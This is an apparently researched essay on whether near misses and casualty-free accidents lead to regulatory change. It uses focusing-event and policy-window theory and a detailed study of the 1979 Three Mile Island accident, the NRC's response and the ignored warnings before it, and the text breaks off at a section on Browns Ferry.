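# Whether near misses without casualties produce regulatory change

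## What are a near miss, a focusing event and a regulatory change?

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, according to the official account, but the United States then changed much of how it regulates nuclear power. Aircraft, chemical plants, banks and other reactors have come close to disaster thousands of times before and since, and as far as anyone can tell, the rules nearly always stayed the same.

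Political scientists study when an accident brings a problem to a legislature's attention. Safety engineers collect reports of near misses so that they can fix a weak part before it fails completely, and psychologists study what people conclude from harm that did not happen. The question of whether near misses lead to regulation has recently come up in writing on artificial intelligence, where some people expect a "warning shot" to have that effect. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that makes a later catastrophe credible to the public or to officials. Some of the disagreement arises because people use "accident", "near miss" and "change" to mean different things.

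### Three grades of event

A near miss is an event in which a dangerous process goes far enough to make serious harm a real possibility, but causes little or none. An accident without casualties destroys property, forces an evacuation or costs a great deal of money, but causes no deaths and few or no lasting injuries. An accident with casualties kills or permanently injures people.

Nuclear regulators have used a finer version of this grading since 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, coordinates a seven-level scale that governments use to tell the public how serious an event was. According to the IAEA's leaflet *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*, levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate an event by its effects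 on people and the environment, its effects on the barriers inside the plant, and whether the layers of protection ("defence in depth") worked as intended. An event that only used up layers of protection can be rated no higher than level 3. For power plants, the level 3 entry is a "near accident" with no safety provisions remaining, and the leaflet's example is a 1989 fire at Vandellós in Spain, in which the station lost safety systems. The degraded emergency power supply at Forsmark in Sweden in 2006 was rated level 2. Near misses can therefore be roughly graded by how many layers of protection were left.

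Three Mile Island is rated level 5 because the reactor core was severely damaged. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, reports in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* that the small releases of radioactivity had no detectable health effects on workers or the public. An earlier version stated more flatly that there were no deaths or injuries. The World Nuclear Association's *Three Mile Island Accident* says that the accident destroyed an almost brand new unit, and an industry body has no motive to exaggerate the damage. Workers did not finish removing the fuel until January 1990.

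By the definitions above, Three Mile Island was an accident without casualties, not a near miss. It is rated two levels above Vandellós, which implies that it was about a hundred times worse, but the factor of ten per level is a design rule, not a measurement. The scale does not rank accidents by deaths alone. The 1999 accident at Tokaimura, Japan, killed workers but is rated level 4, one level below Three Mile Island.

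Comparing Three Mile Island with near misses that changed nothing mixes two questions. To learn whether regulatory change requires deaths, one has to compare accidents that killed nobody with accidents that killed people. To learn whether it requires any damage at all, one has to compare accidents without casualties with near misses. Three Mile Island is good evidence that regulators will act without deaths, but poor evidence that they will act after a near miss, because the accident wrecked the reactor and the clean-up took more than a decade.

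The definition of a near miss is not sharp. Competent engineers can disagree about whether serious harm was a real possibility, since that harm did not happen. An event that seemed to do little harm can also turn out, some months later, to have cost a great deal of money.

### What makes an event a focusing event

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which he based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy. He used it loosely, to mean a disaster, a symbol that suddenly caught on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, of North Carolina State University, narrowed the idea enough to test it in his 1997 book, *After Disaster*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, reproduces his definition, explained clause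 by clause below.

A focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. Its suddenness separates it from a build-up of bad statistics, which can also alert officials, but gradually. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues argue that Covid-19 was not a focusing event in the classic sense, partly because experts had expected a pandemic and partly because the harm spread over many months. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), a conference paper he labelled a work in progress, Birkland suspects that events may stop focusing attention once they become frequent. If he is right, an industry that has a near miss every week will get little attention for any one of them.

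Next, a reasonable person could define the event as harmful "or revealing the possibility of future harms". The quoted words cover near misses, because the event need not have killed anyone or broken anything if people can fairly take it as a sign of harm to come. Kingdon had already allowed for this when he wrote that a disaster can serve as a warning of a greater crisis later.

The actual or suggested harms fall, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest, such as a bank's depositors or the people who live downwind of a reactor.

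Finally, officials and the public learn of a focusing event at virtually the same time. Many near misses probably don't meet this criterion, because a pilot, plant operator or inspector knows first and the public finds out much later or never. This gives anyone who would prefer a quiet outcome time to establish their own account of the event.

People can dispute whether an event meets Birkland's definition because it includes the word "reasonably". Birkland writes that an event gains attention if participants can make a prima facie case that it reveals something bad. This is easy after an air crash, because there are victims and pictures. After a near miss, advocates of change have to make that case without such evidence, and their opponents can reply that the safeguards held. The nuclear industry gave that reply about Three Mile Island, where the damage was out of sight.

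Birkland also uses the term "potential focusing event" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw. In his own work, he compared what happened in the two years after an event with the number of people killed, the value of the property damaged and the number of people the event might affect. The definition therefore covers events that could focus attention. Whether an event did so is a separate finding, and calling it a focusing event only after a law has passed explains nothing about the law.

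### Streams and windows

Attention alone does not make policy, and Kingdon's larger theory explains what else is needed. He described three streams that run mostly independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want government to deal with. The policy stream contains proposals, which the policy community (the officials, firms, experts and campaigners who regularly work on one area) drafts and redrafts, often for years before anybody in power takes an interest. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the party balance and pressure from organised groups. Occasionally the three come together for a short time, which Kingdon called a policy window. Policy entrepreneurs, his term for people who invest time and money in a favoured solution, use the window to attach that solution to the problem of the day.

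The 1989 oil spill from the tanker *Exxon Valdez* in Alaska shows how these parts combine. Television made the problem plain by showing oiled birds, sea mammals and beaches in a place that Americans thought of as pristine. Proposals already existed because Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation. The politics also changed, as environmental groups testified before congressional committees more often than before the spill and oil companies, by Birkland's count, less often. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990.

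If no proposal had been ready, the spill might have produced only hearings. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) argue more generally that attention often shifts to another problem before anyone has worked out a solution from scratch, so the solution has to exist in advance, and that most windows for change close before anyone uses them. Delay therefore helps defenders of the status quo, who, as Birkland observes, need only hold out until the pressure to "do something" eases and people begin to notice what the remedies would cost.

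It also helps if there have been other similar events, because people can dismiss a single event as a fluke. Kingdon found that every mention of air accidents in his interviews with transport experts came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 in Chicago in 1979. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues cite later research which similarly found that policy windows opened after experience had accumulated and seldom after a one-off event.

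In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis found 3,459 journal articles from 2014 to 2022 that cited Kingdon's framework, and judged that only 334 of them applied it. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers who apply the framework define and measure its terms inconsistently. The framework is useful for making sense of a case after the fact, but it should not be expected to predict one.

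### A ladder of responses

"Regulatory change" needs as careful a definition as "near miss". *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, a Brookings Institution report (Signé, 2026), describes how Nicole Herweg and colleagues split Kingdon's policy window in two. In the "agenda window", a problem and a proposal come together, and in the "decision window", someone has to get the proposal past the people who can veto it. Many issues get through the first window but not the second. Even finer categories of response help when comparing events across industries.

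| Rung | What happens | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Newspapers cover the event; legislators hold hearings and introduce bills | Nobody |
| Inquiry | A government, legislature or agency appoints people to find the causes and recommend remedies | Nobody |
| Voluntary commitment | Firms promise a practice, or set up a body to watch one another | Those who sign, for as long as they choose to keep to it |
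| Agency guidance | A regulator publishes its view of how firms should comply | Nobody directly; a firm may comply in another way |
| Binding agency rule | A regulator issues a regulation under powers that a statute gives it | Every firm the regulation covers, on pain of penalties |
| Statute | A legislature passes a law | Everyone the law covers, often including the regulator |

The rungs rank responses by legal force, not by how much they improve safety. A voluntary commitment is well down the ladder but can still be a major change. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the NRC calls the industry's own "policing" group and lists among the major changes since the accident. Even a statute may do very little. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster does not prove that anybody learned from it, since many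 such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

Whether an event produced change therefore depends on the rung. On the rung of attention, the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, which killed many people, clearly did. People blamed guns, video games, lax parents and underfunded schools, and Congress and the press argued over all of it. The shooting also produced change on the rung of statute, but in Birkland's account Congress enacted only harsher penalties for school shooters and more money for school security. Somebody who had hoped for restrictions on guns would say that nothing changed. All of these answers are correct, so an author who reports only one of them can make the same event look like a success or a failure.

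Governments sometimes pass a law before they investigate the event that prompted it. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but did not create the commission that investigated them until more than a year later. Birkland notes that many, if not most, of the Act's provisions had been on the wish list of the political right for years. The Act's content owed more to these existing proposals than to anything the attacks had revealed about airport screening or cockpit doors.

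Whether a study finds regulatory change also depends on how long after the event it counts changes. Birkland uses two years, which is long enough to capture hearings and many statutes. But DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues work with an estimate that some policy takes a decade or more to appear, and a short count could miss a slow agency rule.

### Why near misses are hard to count

Nobody can say what share of near misses leads to a binding rule, because the count of near misses and the count of those that led to a rule are both unreliable.

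The number of recorded near misses depends on who reports them. An event that an operator notices and corrects without telling anyone appears in no database. The IAEA tells readers not to use its event scale to compare the safety of countries, plants or organisations, because events at level 2 and above are few and governments differ in what they disclose about minor ones. Regulation also affects how much is reported. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required plants to notify it immediately of significant events, so a rise in recorded events after 1979 could reflect more events or only more reporting.

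Near misses that led to a rule are easier to count than those that did not, because they are recorded in the rule's history. A near miss that changed nothing has no such record unless investigators look for it after a later disaster. Birkland admits a version of this problem in his own field, where scholars tend to study areas prone to disaster and so may be "selecting our cases on the dependent variable", that is, choosing cases because the thing they want to explain happened in them.

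Counting only reported or remembered near misses can greatly overstate how often they lead to regulation. Suppose, hypothetically, that an industry has 1,000 near misses in ten years and files reports on 200 of them, and that 4 of the reported ones lead to a new binding rule. The true share is 0.4 per cent, but an analyst using the reports would calculate 2 per cent. A historian who remembers those 4 and 6 other dramatic near misses would calculate 40 per cent, a hundred times the true figure, even with every fact about each event correct. The cases are better used to compare events that were similar in danger and setting but had different regulatory outcomes, and to look for what else differed between them.

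## What did Three Mile Island change in nuclear regulation?

Three Mile Island is the best-known case of regulators acting after an accident that killed nobody. Most of the change came from the NRC, within about a year and a half, and fairly little came from Congress. Some of it had begun before the accident.

### Five days in 1979

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators of the station's second reactor stopped. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Pressure in the cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to bring it down. The valve then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not know that cooling water was escaping as steam.

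The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core. The operators relied on the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure, and that level stayed high while the core lost water. According to the NRC, they cut back the emergency cooling water because it might fill the pressurizer completely, and turned off the main pumps because these had begun to vibrate. The water then fell below the top of the core, and the fuel overheated and melted.

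Nobody knew in 1979 that the reactor core had melted. Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, reports that engineers first lowered a camera into the reactor in July 1982 and did not have strong evidence of melting until February 1985. They eventually estimated that about half the core had melted. Walker believes that officials would have ordered a full evacuation if they had understood this in 1979. Because the melting was still unknown, the inquiries and most of the new rules were based on a milder accident than the one that had happened.

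Reports of the danger changed from day to day. On Thursday the public heard that the danger to people outside the plant had passed. On Friday Pennsylvania's governor, Richard Thornburgh, advised pregnant women and pre-school children living nearby to leave, and many other residents left too. On Saturday the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, talked to reporters about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor and a possible wider evacuation. The bubble was gone by the following Tuesday. Congressional staff later released transcripts of the commissioners' closed meetings, in which Hendrie compared himself and the governor to "a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions". Senators of both parties had already attacked the agency, and the transcripts made its position worse.

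*The China Syndrome* opened in more than six hundred American cinemas on 16 March, twelve days before the accident. The film is about a television reporter who witnesses a near accident at a Californian nuclear plant and a utility that dismisses it as a routine malfunction. A character warns that a meltdown could make an area the size of Pennsylvania uninhabitable. The film must have affected how people understood the news from Three Mile Island, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the accident.

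### The doses and the dispute about cancer

The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people around the plant received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation above the normal background. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem, and the area's natural background is 100 to 125 millirem a year. The highest dose anyone could have received at the edge of the site was below 100 millirem. The most worrying substance was iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland. The core held about 64 million curies (a measure of radioactivity) of it, and Walker reports that fewer than 20 curies escaped. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 released about 7 million curies.

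The official finding of no detectable health effects does not rule out a small number of cases. In May 1979 a team from three federal agencies projected about one additional fatal cancer among people living within fifty miles, and about two additional cases of harm of any kind, including non-fatal cancers and genetic damage. Nobody could detect one extra death among the hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths expected in that population anyway.

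Some people thought the official dose estimates were far too low. Chauncey Kepford, a chemist who represented an anti-nuclear coalition, told a House subcommittee that hundreds or even thousands of people might die. He argued that still air had kept the radioactive gas aloft until it was beyond the ground monitors, which reached only fifteen miles out. NRC officials replied that aircraft had followed the plume and found that radiation levels fell with distance. Kepford was right that early ground monitoring was thin, since the NRC added its own instruments only on the fourth day, but little evidence supported his theory about where the gas went.

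Researchers later disagreed about whether hospital records showed that the accident had caused cancer. In 1990 Maureen Hatch, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, and her colleagues published a study of cancer within ten miles of the plant from 1975 to 1985. They found a small rise in 1982 but no link between people's cancers and their likely doses, and suggested that stress might explain the rise. One co-author, Jan Beyea, was a prominent critic of nuclear power, which makes the study hard to dismiss as an industry defence. In 1997 Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data and concluded that radiation had increased leukaemia and lung cancer. They thought Hatch's team had started from a bias against finding an effect, and Hatch's team called their article "tendentious and unbalanced". Evelyn Talbott's group at the University of Pittsburgh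 then followed 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. Up to 1998 they found about as many cancers as they expected, apart from a slight excess among people with higher doses, which may have been chance.

On balance, the evidence favours the official account, though Wing's reanalysis shows that this conclusion depends on dose estimates that nobody can now improve. The dispute matters less for the question of regulatory change, because officials introduced the first new rules in 1979 and 1980, before anyone had done a long-term cancer study, and so were not responding to known deaths.

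### Kemeny and Rogovin

President Jimmy Carter announced an independent commission eight days after the accident and chose John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, to lead it. The White House excluded anyone with strong views for or against nuclear power. The commissioners had six months, and their staff took more than 150 depositions. Kemeny delivered the findings on 30 October 1979.

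The Kemeny commission concluded that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if not for human failures. It blamed shallow training, a confusing mass of control-room alarms and an industry-wide preoccupation with hardware. It also said the NRC had sometimes put the industry's convenience above safety and had done too little with reports from other plants, including one about a similar sequence of events at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977. It concluded that the NRC, as it then stood, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

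The NRC paid for a second inquiry, led by the Washington lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. It cost about $3 million and used more than fifty of the agency's own staff and twenty-five outside lawyers and consultants. Rogovin reported in January 1980, largely agreeing with Kemeny, and wrote that the NRC was not so much badly managed as not managed at all. The *Washington Post* called the result a disappointment because it contained little that was new. But two separately funded inquiries, one of them the NRC's own, had now found the same faults. That left the agency little room to argue that the operators alone had caused the accident, as its inspectors had nearly concluded in July 1979.

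The effect of the recommendations depended on who took them up. Carter's staff endorsed 38 of the Kemeny Commission's 44 recommendations. They rejected the most drastic, which was to replace the five-member NRC with a new agency under a single administrator, partly because no key member of Congress supported it. The commission had also considered calling for a moratorium on construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. In December, Carter said that nuclear power was an energy source of last resort but that the country could not abandon it. He removed Hendrie as NRC chairman, but not as a commissioner, and proposed a reorganisation to strengthen the chairman's powers.

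### What became binding

The table places the main responses on the ladder from attention to statute.

| Rung | Response | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Congressional hearings; a Washington rally of at least 65,000 people | April and May 1979 |
| Inquiry | The Kemeny and Rogovin inquiries; two internal NRC reviews | April 1979 to January 1980 |
| Voluntary commitment | Nuclear Safety Analysis Center; Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | 1979 and January 1980 |
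| Agency guidance | The NRC's action plan, until the agency turned its items into requirements | May 1980 |
| Binding agency rule | Emergency planning as a condition of an operating licence | August 1980 |
| Statute | Higher maximum fines | 1980 |

After Three Mile Island, the NRC imposed some binding measures without making formal rules. In 1979 it suspended new construction permits and operating licences while it worked out what to change. President Carter supported the pause and asked the commissioners to end it within six months. The agency's action plan turned the lessons of the accident into a long list of tasks, many of which reached the plants as orders or licence conditions. A utility that ignored these risked its licence. Owners had to install instruments that showed the water level and the position of the relief valve, and had to improve their hydrogen control and radiation monitoring.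 The NRC also set up direct telephone lines from every operating plant to its headquarters and created a new office to analyse reports of operating problems.

The emergency planning rule had the most contested history. Under the rule of August 1980, the NRC would not grant a new operating licence without a satisfactory emergency plan, and owners of existing plants had to prepare adequate procedures. The agency asked for preparations against direct exposure within about ten miles of a plant and against contaminated food within about fifty. These plans needed the help of state and local governments, so a state that disliked a plant could block it by refusing to help. The nuclear industry and many members of Congress foresaw this. In July 1979 the Senate three times narrowly rejected proposals to let the NRC write plans for uncooperative states, on the ground that emergency planning was traditionally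 the states' responsibility. Because Congress did not act, the rule gave opponents of nuclear power more influence than the NRC probably wanted.

Operator training was weak before the accident. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, drawing on a 1980 Senate investigation, reports that candidates could pass the licensing examination with 70 per cent. They needed a high-school education and two years in a power plant, only one of which had to be in a nuclear plant. Their courses covered routine procedures and minor faults, not unforeseen accidents. After the accident the NRC tightened the requirements for senior operators, required more practice on simulators and became more involved in examinations. It took much longer to decide whether to require a minimum level of education for operators. New requirements did not always change behaviour. In 1981 the NRC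 found that two shift supervisors at Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor had cheated on their senior licence examinations.

Resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant for the NRC, are the clearest example of a change for which people give the accident too much credit. The NRC and Walker both say the programme was first authorised in 1977, although *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes it as a new initiative beginning in 1979. After the accident, the agency expanded the programme and sped it up so that every operating plant had an inspector. It now has at least two at each site.

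The accident also kept an undamaged reactor closed for six years. The station's first reactor was down for refuelling when the accident happened, and the NRC did not let it restart until the company had shown it could run the reactor competently. A local group persuaded a federal appeals court in 1982 that the agency must also assess the psychological harm a restart would do to neighbours. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1983, so the licensing decision did not take account of fear, the clearest harm to people living nearby. The reactor returned to service in October 1985.

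### The industry polices itself

Within two weeks of the accident, the chief executives of the nuclear utilities formed a committee. They realised that a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin all of them. The committee created the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center to study the technical causes, and then the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which began work in January 1980 with an annual budget of $11 million and plans for a staff of two hundred.

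INPO inspects plants, rates them against its own standards and relies on peer pressure among executives. One scholar whom Walker quotes called its method "management by embarrassment". The executives wanted safer plants, but they also wanted to keep the NRC out of decisions about how they managed them. INPO does not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge how strict it is.

The best evidence that INPO had influence comes from 1987, when it emerged that operators and supervisors at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years. INPO pressed the utility's board to replace its chief executive and operating officials, and the board did so. INPO's pressure was probably more persuasive because the NRC was keeping the plant shut, so the case does not show what a voluntary body could have done alone.

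### What Congress did

Congress held its first hearing a week after the accident and asked the NRC hard questions for more than a year, but it enacted little beyond raising the limit on NRC fines. In October 1979 the NRC fined Metropolitan Edison, the plant's operator, a record $155,000 for breaking the agency's rules. The fine would have been $725,000 without a legal cap. In 1980, according to *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry*, Congress raised the maximum from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation, so two violations could bring a larger fine than Metropolitan Edison's.

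The main argument against treating Three Mile Island as a great focusing event comes from Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997), which compared nuclear accidents with oil spills, earthquakes and hurricanes, and concluded that Three Mile Island had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill. The spill did highly visible damage, which outraged the public. The effects of Three Mile Island were intangible, because nobody outside could see into the reactor and experts disagreed about whether anyone had been hurt. Nuclear politics was also already so polarised that each side could fit the accident into its existing arguments.

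The NRC's own assessment seems to contradict Birkland's. In its 2009 *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the agency stated that no other event had had as much impact on nuclear regulation. Walker calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Ahearne (1989), in *Regulatory Impact of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Accident*, wrote that the major changes occurred inside the NRC. Before the accident, by his account, technical professionals from the industry and the agency had solved problems together comfortably. Afterwards they dealt with each other at arm's length, as adversaries, and legal argument dominated. These sources are not independent, since Walker worked for the NRC and Ahearne was the commissioner who replaced Hendrie as chairman. But they were in a position to know, and Ahearne's account does not flatter his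 former agency.

The two views are compatible because they describe different institutions. Birkland's contrast with the *Exxon Valdez* concerns legislation, which only Congress can pass. The NRC already had the legal power to set conditions for licences, write rules and stop issuing permits, so it could change most of what it did without a new statute. Congress had to act on oil spills because the dispute was about the law itself, which legislators had been unable to agree on for fourteen years. The NRC's staff could also learn about the accident from the plant's instruments and the inquiries' findings, without pictures of damage. One commissioner called the accident a searing experience for the agency's technical experts.

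In Sweden, Three Mile Island affected nuclear policy mainly through national politics. Swedish parties had been fighting over nuclear power since before the 1976 election. The Social Democrats, then in opposition, had resisted calls for a referendum but accepted one within days of the accident. In March 1980 voters chose among three proposals, all of which would eventually have ended nuclear power. Two of them, which together won about 58 per cent, allowed up to twelve reactors to operate in the meantime. The third, which won just under 39 per cent, would have closed the reactors already running within ten years. Parliament then decided that Sweden should give up nuclear power by 2010, but that year, with most of the reactors still running, it voted to let owners replace them with new ones.

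### How much would have happened anyway?

Many people remember Three Mile Island as the event that stopped Americans building reactors, but the orders had collapsed years earlier.

| Period | Reactors ordered by American utilities |
|---|---|
| 1966–1968 | 68 |
| 1971 | 23 |
| 1972 | 39 |
| 1973 | 44 |
| 1975–1978 | 11 in four years |

Walker attributes the fall mainly to the energy crisis that began in late 1973. The crisis raised fuel prices and inflation, which made borrowing expensive, and the slump that followed slowed growth in electricity demand. Nuclear plants were hit harder than coal plants because they cost more to build. By late 1975 utilities had postponed 122 of their 191 planned or unfinished nuclear projects and cancelled nine. A year before the accident, *Business Week* said the industry might collapse.

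Opposition to nuclear power was also well established before the accident. A court had ruled in 1971 that the government must consider the environmental effects of nuclear plants much more fully. In the early 1970s critics and officials argued in public about whether emergency cooling systems would work, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader joined the critics in 1972. The NRC's resident inspector programme dated from 1977. The NRC lists fire protection among the changes since Three Mile Island, but a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had already led to work on it.

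Public support for nuclear power fell after the accident, though polls differed on how much. In *New York Times*–CBS polls, support for building more plants fell from 69 per cent in July 1977 to 46 per cent a week after the accident. Some of that fall may have happened before the accident, because the polls were nearly two years apart. The Harris poll recorded a much smaller drop, from 57 to 52 per cent. Gallup found that 65 per cent of Americans opposed closing all the reactors in operation.

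The accident's influence is clearer in what regulators paid attention to. Before 1979 both the industry and the NRC had treated reactor safety mainly as a matter of equipment, and regarded a severe accident as almost inconceivable. In 1977 an engineer, Carlyle Michelson, warned that the water level in the pressurizer could mislead operators about the core. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, and the NRC both received drafts of his work, but neither pursued them. Without the accident, operator training, control-room design and emergency planning would probably not have become urgent in 1980. New reactor orders would have stopped either way, and regulation would probably have kept tightening, but more slowly and with most of the effort still going into equipment.

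### Was the response excessive?

Devanney, a supporter of nuclear power who wants the NRC abolished, criticizes the response to the accident in *TMI Lessons*, a post on his blog. He argues that the accident disproved two claims. The first was the industry's assurance that a large release of radioactivity was too unlikely to worry about. He thinks such releases are inevitable, and estimates one at least as large as Three Mile Island's for every 4,000 years of reactor operation. At that rate, 25,000 large reactors would have about six a year. The second claim was that a release does intolerable harm. He points out that nobody could detect any harm from the doses at Three Mile Island. In his view, the sensible reaction would have been to accept that accidents happen and treat reactors like other hazardous but useful machinery.

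In his account, the inquiries found that the regulator had failed, yet prescribed more regulators, more procedures and more paperwork. Kemeny's commission had itself warned that a vast body of regulations leads companies to concentrate on compliance instead of safety. Walker accepts that the NRC's new requirements added significantly to the cost of both finished and unfinished plants. By early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, though not all because of the NRC. Walker also lists falling demand, high interest rates, long delays, public protests and, in some cases, very poor construction.

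The NRC says that plants became much safer. According to its fact sheet, the average plant had almost 2.5 significant safety events in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007. Unplanned automatic shutdowns across the industry fell from more than 500 to about 50. Plants also produced power for 50 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and about 70 per cent a decade later, which is evidence against the view that the new rules strangled them.

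The NRC's comparison starts six years after the accident, so it cannot show whether the trend changed in 1979. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* fills some of the gap by reporting a fall in automatic shutdowns from 7.3 per reactor in 1980 to 4.5 in 1985, but that series also begins after the accident. Nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the NRC, how much from INPO and how much from operators gaining experience. The figures are enough to reject the claim that nothing useful came of the reforms, but not to show that each new requirement was worth its cost.

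Devanney and the NRC disagree mainly about who should make companies prevent accidents. Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, on top of the loss of the plant, and Devanney considers that reason enough for strict precautions, even leaving radiation aside. He would have insurers certify plants and would make those responsible for an accident pay for it. INPO is the closest thing to a test of this idea because it also relies on companies' financial interest in avoiding accidents. But it has always worked alongside a regulator that could close a plant, so its record is only weak evidence for doing without one.

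How much precaution was reasonable also depends on how near the accident came to being far worse. Half the core melted, and the steel vessel holding it survived temperatures it was not designed for. In 1993, after a five-year international study, researchers concluded that the vessel had been stronger than experts believed, but they could not work out how close it had come to failing. Reactor experts thought that even if the vessel had failed, there was little chance of a large release of radioactivity from the containment building.

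## Why did other nuclear near misses change less?

Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, operators at another American plant faced the same kind of stuck valve and made the same mistake. The NRC and the reactor's manufacturer both investigated, but neither told other plants how to avoid the mistake. The NRC also dealt with a serious fire in 1975 and a badly corroded reactor in 2002. All these events involved the same industry and regulator as Three Mile Island, and mostly the same law, so fewer factors can explain why the responses differed.

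In *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"*, Blandford and May define a near miss as a reactor event that raises the risk of core damage enough for the NRC to send an inspection team. By that definition, the regulator always knows about a near miss, even if hardly anyone else does. Blandford and May observe that the media closely followed the inquiries into Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima but gave much less attention to lesser incidents.

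### Davis-Besse, 1977

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a Babcock and Wilcox reactor like the one at Three Mile Island, lost the water supply to a steam generator. A relief valve opened and stuck open, as one later did at Three Mile Island. The operators apparently relied on the rising water level in the pressurizer, and wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling.

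According to the Kemeny Commission's report on Three Mile Island, a similar incident at the Davis-Besse plant in 1977 had no serious consequences. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and the operators closed a back-up valve about twenty minutes after the relief valve stuck open. At Three Mile Island, the reactor was near full power and the leak lasted more than two hours.

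Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event, argues in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the Three Mile Island crew did what they had been trained to do. If he is right, the Davis-Besse event exposed a fault in how the industry trained its operators, and any crew with the same kind of reactor might have acted as the Three Mile Island crew did.

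### Where the warnings stopped

At least four people saw the danger before March 1979. They worked for three different organisations.

Bert Dunn, a senior engineer at Babcock and Wilcox, gave the most exact warning. In an internal memorandum thirteen months before the accident, he asked the company to give operators more precise instructions. He wrote that if the Davis-Besse event had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. The Kemeny commission found that the memorandum "fell between the cracks", and the company's customers never heard about it. The commission concluded that the company could have prevented the accident by heeding Dunn. His remedy was also cheap, since it required no new equipment.

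An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error. The agency did not notify the utilities.

Carlyle Michelson worked for the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federally owned power company that ran Browns Ferry. His analysis of the misleading pressurizer level went to Babcock and Wilcox in April 1978. The company took nine months to reply and told none of its customers, although Dunn had already raised much the same concern. Michelson's work also reached the NRC and its panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, but went no further.

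J. S. Creswell, an NRC inspector in the region that included Ohio, thought the agency should tell its licensing boards, which hear applications for reactor licences, about the problems with the pressurizer. Others at the NRC disagreed, and the agency did not tell the boards. It reconsidered after the accident at Three Mile Island. In an internal memorandum, *Safety Concerns*, Mattson (1979) divided Creswell's seven concerns among three groups of NRC staff and asked for their views by 15 June. Four of the concerns went to the task force on the accident's lessons.

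All four warnings reached somebody who could have told the operators, but no one did. One reason is that the NRC's licensing reviews concentrated on large breaks in the cooling pipes. The Kemeny commission found that the agency had paid too little attention to small leaks, such as those through a stuck relief valve, and to how likely they were. Another reason may be that stuck valves had become routine. The commission counted nine earlier cases at Babcock and Wilcox plants, while the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* counts eleven. Either count fits Birkland's suspicion that frequent events lose their power to focus attention.

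One of the valves had stuck at Three Mile Island itself about a year before the accident. After that near miss, the company added an indicator light to the control room, but the light showed only that the controls had signalled the valve to close, not whether it had closed. On 28 March 1979, the light helped mislead the operators into thinking the valve was shut.

Sending the warnings out might not have been enough. At Three Mile Island, analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports on operating experience at other plants. The reports could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on the subject. An instruction from the manufacturer or an order from the NRC would have been harder to overlook than another such report.

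The warnings before Three Mile Island were too specific for their importance to be only a product of hindsight. Dunn had described the mistake, the condition that would make it dangerous and the probable result, and Michelson, working at a different organisation, had identified the same problem. Still, it is easy to overrate a warning after a disaster. Babcock and Wilcox and the NRC must have received many concerns that came to nothing. An NRC official whose staff had gone to Davis-Besse in 1977 remembered that event as rather dramatic, because steam and water had burst into the containment building, but testified that it took several weeks after Three Mile Island to notice that the two events were similar.

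The Soviet Union had a similar failure. Events at the Leningrad plant in 1975 and the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 revealed problems in the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, including that a shutdown could briefly increase the nuclear reaction. An international advisory group quoted by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that designers, operators and regulators did not understand how important this information was and essentially ignored it.

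### The fire at Browns Ferry

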